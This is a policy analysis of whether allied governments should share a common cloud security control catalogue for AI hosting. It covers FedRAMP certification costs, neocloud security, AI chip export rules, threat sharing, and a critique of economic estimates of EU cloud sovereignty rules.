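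Buyers also need a reason to use the result. A provider won't pay for a certificate that no purchasing rule mentions, which was ESCloud's problem. Governments could tell agencies to accept an allied audit for the controls it covers unless they record a specific reason to test again. This would fix the problem while leaving the final decision with each government. It would be stronger than New Zealand's approach and much weaker than the EU's automatic recognition.

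Finally, the receiving government has to know when an assessment result no longer holds. If FedRAMP revoked a certificate that a Japanese ministry relied on, the ministry would need to learn of the revocation and the reason for it when American agencies do, so it could decide whether to move its data.

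## What a shared catalogue would change for AI hosting

A common catalogue would take years to negotiate and steady work to maintain, so its benefits must justify the effort. ITIF expects aligned controls and audits to reduce compliance work, improve security and increase competition. For AI hosting, governments might also hope for a known minimum standard for neoclouds, a common condition for exporting AI chips and models, and faster warnings about attacks.

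### The cost and delay of certification

The best public figures on cost come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In January 2024, GAO's *Cloud Security* reported that eight providers had spent an estimated $12.4 million to pursue FedRAMP certificates, an average of about $1.55 million. The figures ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, partly because companies counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered staff, contractors and changes to its systems.

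Agencies that sponsored a provider also spent money, usually $69,000 to $400,000 per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each of 27 services, or roughly $10 million in total. GAO found that the White House budget office had never told agencies how to track these costs, so the office could not know whether its reforms were saving money.

A provider has to improve its systems only once, so in each new country it mainly repeats the audit and the paperwork. Most of the saving from a shared catalogue therefore depends on mutual recognition, meaning that countries accept each other's audits. Suppose a provider pays an assessor $367,000 in each of four countries, or $1.47 million in all. If three of those countries accepted the first audit for two-thirds of their controls, and the fees fell in proportion, the provider would save $734,000, half its total bill.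 If the countries shared only the wording of their controls, each would still want a full audit, and the provider would save little more than writing time.

The United States has reduced authorisation delays without help from any ally. FedRAMP had averaged fewer than 50 authorisations a year for five years and had a backlog of more than 75 services, but it completed 144 authorisations in fiscal year 2025, according to its timeline (FedRAMP, 2025). GSA, the agency that houses the programme, says authorisations used to take over a year on average and now take about five weeks (GSA, 2025).

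Some of that speed came from reviewing less. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, and its board let the final review focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk" (FedRAMP, 2025). That may be a sensible division of work, but a foreign government should know about it before relying on one of those certificates.

In July 2025, GAO reported that officials at three of the 12 agencies it studied (NASA, Veterans Affairs and GSA itself) had experienced delays in acquiring generative AI because of the time FedRAMP certification took. GAO didn't measure the delays, and other problems were more common. Ten agencies said existing federal policy might not suit generative AI or could hinder its use, eight had trouble getting computing power and other technical resources, and seven lacked funding.

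GSA (2025) gave AI services priority the following month. In November 2026, Perplexity became the first company to earn a full Class C certificate on the 20x route (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT already had a pilot certificate at that level, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process. American agencies that want American AI services can therefore expect shorter waits whether or not a common catalogue exists. The catalogue would matter more to a French or Korean AI company that has passed an audit at home and wants to sell to American agencies.

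### A known minimum for neoclouds

The AI companies that Will names sell access to models, and none is a neocloud. CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius have advertised SOC 2 reports, and CoreWeave and Nebius have also advertised ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. Both are useful, but a customer can't assume from either that the provider clears a chip's memory between tenants or limits how fast data can leave the building.

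The Atlantic Council brief from March 2026 warns that newer AI clouds may lack the mature security operations of the largest providers. It doesn't measure the difference, and newer companies can also have advantages, such as fewer old systems to maintain. Customers currently have little common evidence for comparing the two groups.

AI hosting can involve a chain of contracts. Brackett reports that Google agreed to use CoreWeave to deliver computing power to OpenAI, and that Oracle hired Crusoe to build capacity for OpenAI's Stargate project. A developer's model may therefore run in a building operated by a company with which the developer has no direct contract. If each contract in the chain named the same controls, the developer could check that no requirement had been dropped.

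Under ITIF's plan each government still chooses its own controls, so a shared catalogue would not by itself create a minimum. To set one, allies would also have to agree on a short baseline for AI hosts, which might include separation of tenants, up-to-date firmware, limits on outbound data and prompt notice when someone steals a customer's model weights. That would be a larger commitment than ITIF asks for, but much smaller than a baseline for every kind of cloud service.

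Government purchasing rules also don't bind private AI developers, which rent most of the machines that hold frontier models. The largest customers have more influence over neoclouds than government buyers do. According to Brackett, Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, so a requirement in Microsoft's contracts could change CoreWeave's practice faster than a requirement in a ministry's contracts. Smaller customers have little bargaining power when chips are scarce, and they would benefit most if large ones adopted the allied baseline. To be sure of reaching private hosts, a government would have to use regulation or export rules.

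### Conditions for exporting chips and models

For four months in 2025, American export rules came close to making cloud security controls a condition for building AI data centres in much of the world. The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published that January, sorted countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy.

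A company could avoid many of those limits if the US Commerce Department approved it as a "validated end user". Approved companies had to meet security conditions that drew on FedRAMP's High baseline. A company approved to build worldwide also had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the closest partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

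The 18 countries did not include India and Singapore, which ITIF counts as like-minded, or Poland, a NATO member. A data centre in Warsaw with excellent security would still have faced limits that one in Madrid would not. ITIF argues against this kind of judgement by nationality, although the rule softened it by letting companies earn more freedom through better security.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with the countries placed in the second group. Washington has since relied more on individual agreements:

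- In August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".
- In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the announcement gave few details of them.
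- A July 2025 executive order set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology. Each package must include measures to secure the models and systems.

All of these agreements could refer to a common catalogue. The EU would know which requirements counted as "in line with" American ones, and an assessor could check a data centre in Abu Dhabi against the same controls as one in Frankfurt. Companies would also have less reason to fear that a rival had negotiated easier terms.

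However, export officials worry at least as much about who uses the chips as about who might break in. They want to stop a buyer from reselling chips to China or renting them to a Chinese military laboratory. SP 800-53 has controls for keeping inventories and identifying users, but it doesn't specify which customers a provider must refuse. Governments would need to add controls to the catalogue for tracking each chip and checking who rents it. For exports of valuable model weights, even FedRAMP's High baseline would be a modest requirement, because it was not written to stop the most capable state attackers, which RAND's top security levels address.

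Tying the catalogue to American export policy would also be risky. FedRAMP is already replacing the impact levels that the diffusion rule relied on, and the United States dropped the rule before companies had to follow it. If the catalogue were used mainly in such rules, allies might see it as a tool of American trade policy and stop contributing. Each government should therefore decide for itself whether to cite the catalogue in its export rules.

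### Faster warnings

In its argument about threat information, ITIF warns that if governments exclude companies from allied countries, joint investigation of incidents becomes harder or even impossible. This is mostly an argument for open markets. It is a good reason to be careful with ownership rules, but a control catalogue wouldn't determine which companies may enter a market.

The catalogue could help with the narrower problem of providers describing security issues in different ways. The Atlantic Council brief mentions two projects that address this, though neither can make providers take part. One, backed by the security company Wiz, keeps a public list of known cloud flaws. The other works on a common data format for security notices.

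Suppose a German AI host discovers that intruders have altered the firmware on its management controllers. If it cites the catalogue's entry on firmware integrity in its warning, a Japanese host can look up which of its automated tests cover that entry and rerun them at once. This might save a few hours during an attack, because without a shared reference an engineer in Tokyo would first have to work out which systems the warning concerns.

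But the Japanese host gains nothing if the German one keeps quiet for fear of lawsuits or embarrassment. The Atlantic Council brief recommends that the United States set up a dedicated centre for sharing AI threat information and that AI safety institutes work with cybersecurity agencies. It also reports that doubts about American support for public flaw databases have led others, including the EU, to build their own. Steady funding for those databases would probably speed up warnings more than a catalogue would.

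### Objections to a common catalogue

A group of governments might include only the controls that every member already accepts. If Korea objected to one control and Italy to another, the strictest requirements could be lost. ITIF's design largely avoids this because including a control in the catalogue doesn't oblige anyone to use it, so the board could accept any sound control that at least one member needs. The risk is greater for a shared baseline, because every control added to it binds all members. Members should be free to exceed the baseline, and buyers should not treat it as a limit on what they can ask for.

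Committees are also slow, and attackers are getting faster. The Atlantic Council brief describes AI tools that found 20 flaws in popular open-source packages and 22 in the Firefox browser. FedRAMP needed more than two years after the White House budget office's reform memo to issue its first full Class C certificate on the new route, even though it is one agency in one country with a legal mandate. A board of a dozen governments would probably be slower. Keeping details such as firmware versions in separate configuration baselines would help, but new chips will sometimes reach data centres before anyone has agreed how to test them.

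Large companies can afford certification more easily. GAO's average cost of $1.55 million would be nearly 8% of annual revenue for a host that earns $20 million, and less than 0.002% for one that earns $100 billion. Smaller companies may also struggle to find a sponsoring agency, a challenge that GAO recorded. A common catalogue could help them enter several markets with one set of documents. But it could also hurt them if private customers and export officials began to require the certificate, because companies that had never sold to a government would then have to pay for one. A cheap entry level, like FedRAMP's Class A, would reduce that problem for low-risk work but not for hosts of valuable models.

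If every provider builds the same defences, one new attack might defeat them all. The Atlantic Council brief notes that cloud providers already share some flaws, partly because they use the same open-source code. A shared catalogue would increase this risk if it required particular products, so it should specify the results providers must achieve and let them choose the method.

If all assessors use the same test procedures, they may all overlook the same problems. Governments could reserve part of each audit, perhaps a fifth of the assessor's time, for tests the assessor chooses. Audits would be slightly harder to compare, but assessors might find problems that the shared tests miss.

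Finally, a provider may work to pass the audit rather than to stop attackers. ProPublica's investigation *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) quotes Tony Sager, who spent more than three decades as a computer scientist at the US National Security Agency, on FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High: "This is not security. This is security theater." A common catalogue would not have made Microsoft supply the missing information. It could even make a weak audit more harmful, because several governments, not just one, might rely on it.

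Security engineers now spend time answering the same question for several governments. With a shared catalogue, they could plausibly spend that time on defence instead, though companies might keep the savings. Allied governments could find out by asking providers in a pilot to record how many hours their engineers spend on audits and on fixing flaws, before and after adopting the catalogue.

### What sovereignty rules might cost

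ITIF cites an estimate that the EU's planned ownership and location rules would cost $31 billion to $659 billion a year. The estimate (€29 billion to €610 billion in the original) comes from Bauer and Lamprecht's *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements*, a study from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a think tank in Brussels. CCIA Europe, part of the trade group that opposes the EU's cloud act, paid for the study, according to its summary. That funding is a reason to look closely at the assumptions, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

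ECIPE (2023) explains the method in the full paper. Simplified, it works like this:

1. Choose which parts of the economy would have to stop using foreign clouds. The narrow scenario covers mainly public services, education and health care, with a smaller share of other sectors. The broad one adds much of private industry.
2. Raise the cost of importing those cloud services until nobody imports them.
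3. Assume how quickly European providers could replace them. After two years they have replaced nothing. After five years they have filled the original gap, but offer only what foreign providers offered at the start.
4. Assume that foreign clouds meanwhile grow by 20% a year, and count the productivity that Europe loses by not using them.

The economic model has no separate cloud industry, so the researchers reduced imports of all computer and information services instead. They assumed that foreign cloud services made up 43% of those imports from outside the EU. According to official American statistics, US cloud exports to the EU were only $2.2 billion in 2022. The researchers thought this far too low and used a market estimate of $33 billion, 15 times as much. Their doubt is reasonable, because an American company's sales through its European subsidiaries may not appear as exports. But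 some of the work behind those sales takes place in European data centres, so a trade model probably should not treat all of the sales as imports.

The losses at two and five years appear in the country tables, Bauer and Lamprecht (2023), *EUCS*.

| Scenario | Foreign cloud services to replace | Yearly loss after two years | Yearly loss after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | €27.7 billion | €610 billion (3.9% of output) | €572 billion (3.6%) |
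| Medium | €19 billion | €317 billion (2.0%) | €555 billion (3.5%) |
| Narrow | €9.6 billion | €29 billion (0.2%) | €537 billion (3.4%) |

The five-year results are hard to believe. In the narrow scenario, the yearly loss grows from €29 billion to €537 billion while European providers are supposed to be catching up with the original demand. The final figure is 56 times the value of the services they had to replace. It is also almost as large as the loss in the broad scenario, which covers nearly three times as much cloud spending. The assumptions for year five are the same in all three scenarios, so the result seems to depend on the forgone productivity growth and hardly at all on the number of sectors covered.

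The two-year results depend heavily on the assumption that European companies could replace nothing in that time. The evidence offered for this is the French Health Data Hub, a public project that was still not running years after it had to abandon its original plan to use Microsoft alone. A single troubled project is weak evidence for all of Europe. In the narrow scenario, the model even shows small gains for France and Belgium after two years.

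ECIPE warns readers "not to take the estimation findings by their face value" and to treat them as a guide to the direction and relative size of the effects. ITIF's summary omits that warning. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2025), describes another early ECIPE estimate, of the economic effects of EU data protection law, as exploratory and says later evidence has not confirmed it. However, CNIL enforces that law and so has an interest in the matter.

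The European Commission's estimate for its cloud act is far lower. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports a total cost of €820 million to €4.4 billion, mostly for moving public bodies' systems to new providers over three years from 2030. This estimate covers the cost of switching, while ECIPE's covers lost output across the economy, including private companies. The Commission, which is assessing its own proposal, expects the benefits to exceed the costs.

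Supporters of sovereignty rules can also cite large figures. *La dépendance technologique au cloud-logiciel américain* (2025), by the consultancy Asterès, estimated the economic effect of Europe's reliance on American cloud services and business software. It was written for Cigref, a French association of large organisations that buy these services. Solutions Magazine's *A unified position on seven areas* puts the study's figure at nearly €264 billion for 2025, which could reach €500 billion in 2032 if it grows by 10% a year. But the money Europeans spend on foreign services isn't all a loss, because they receive the services. Asterès itself calls for more reliable data on trade in computer services.

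A second Asterès study for Cigref looks at prices, which are a better measure of harm. The 54 heads of IT surveyed reported that their cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, and by as much as 51% at contract renewal (CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026)). ActuIA's *Cigref* reports that the study puts the resulting overcharge at €140 billion a year and lists AI features bundled into other products as a significant cause. The price rises are probably real, but 54 buyers are a small sample for a figure that covers all of Europe. Some of the increase may pay for better services, though half of those surveyed said they couldn't measure the benefits of the bundled AI.

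Neither side's figures include the cost of a sudden shutdown. An American order that cut off even a few large customers could do severe damage, but nobody knows how likely such an order is. A fair comparison would include both this risk and the higher prices and weaker services that Europeans might get from a protected market.

A common catalogue would not save any of these sums. It would leave each government's ownership rules in place, so the losses that ECIPE predicts would still occur. The catalogue would save money by reducing repeated audits, which at GAO's prices would save a typical provider hundreds of thousands of dollars in each new country.
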